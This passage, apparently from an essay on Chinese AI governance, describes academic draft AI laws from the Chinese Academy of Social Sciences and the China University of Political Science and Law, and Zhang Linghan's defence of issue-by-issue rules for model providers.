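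Scholars have written their own draft laws, which have no legal force. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhi works, and another from the China University of Political Science and Law. The academy's draft would create a dedicated AI regulator, require licenses for high-risk activities and set separate obligations for foundation models. Those separate obligations would meet part of Qin's objection and resemble Zhi's separation of roles, but the academy's draft is not evidence of Zhi's own views.

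For now, specific rules govern model providers. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends this approach, much as Zhi does, as a quick response to concrete problems as they arise. Within three years it has produced detailed duties on labelling and companion chatbots, but there is not yet a rule on which company must fix a model when one firm trains it and another offers it to the public.
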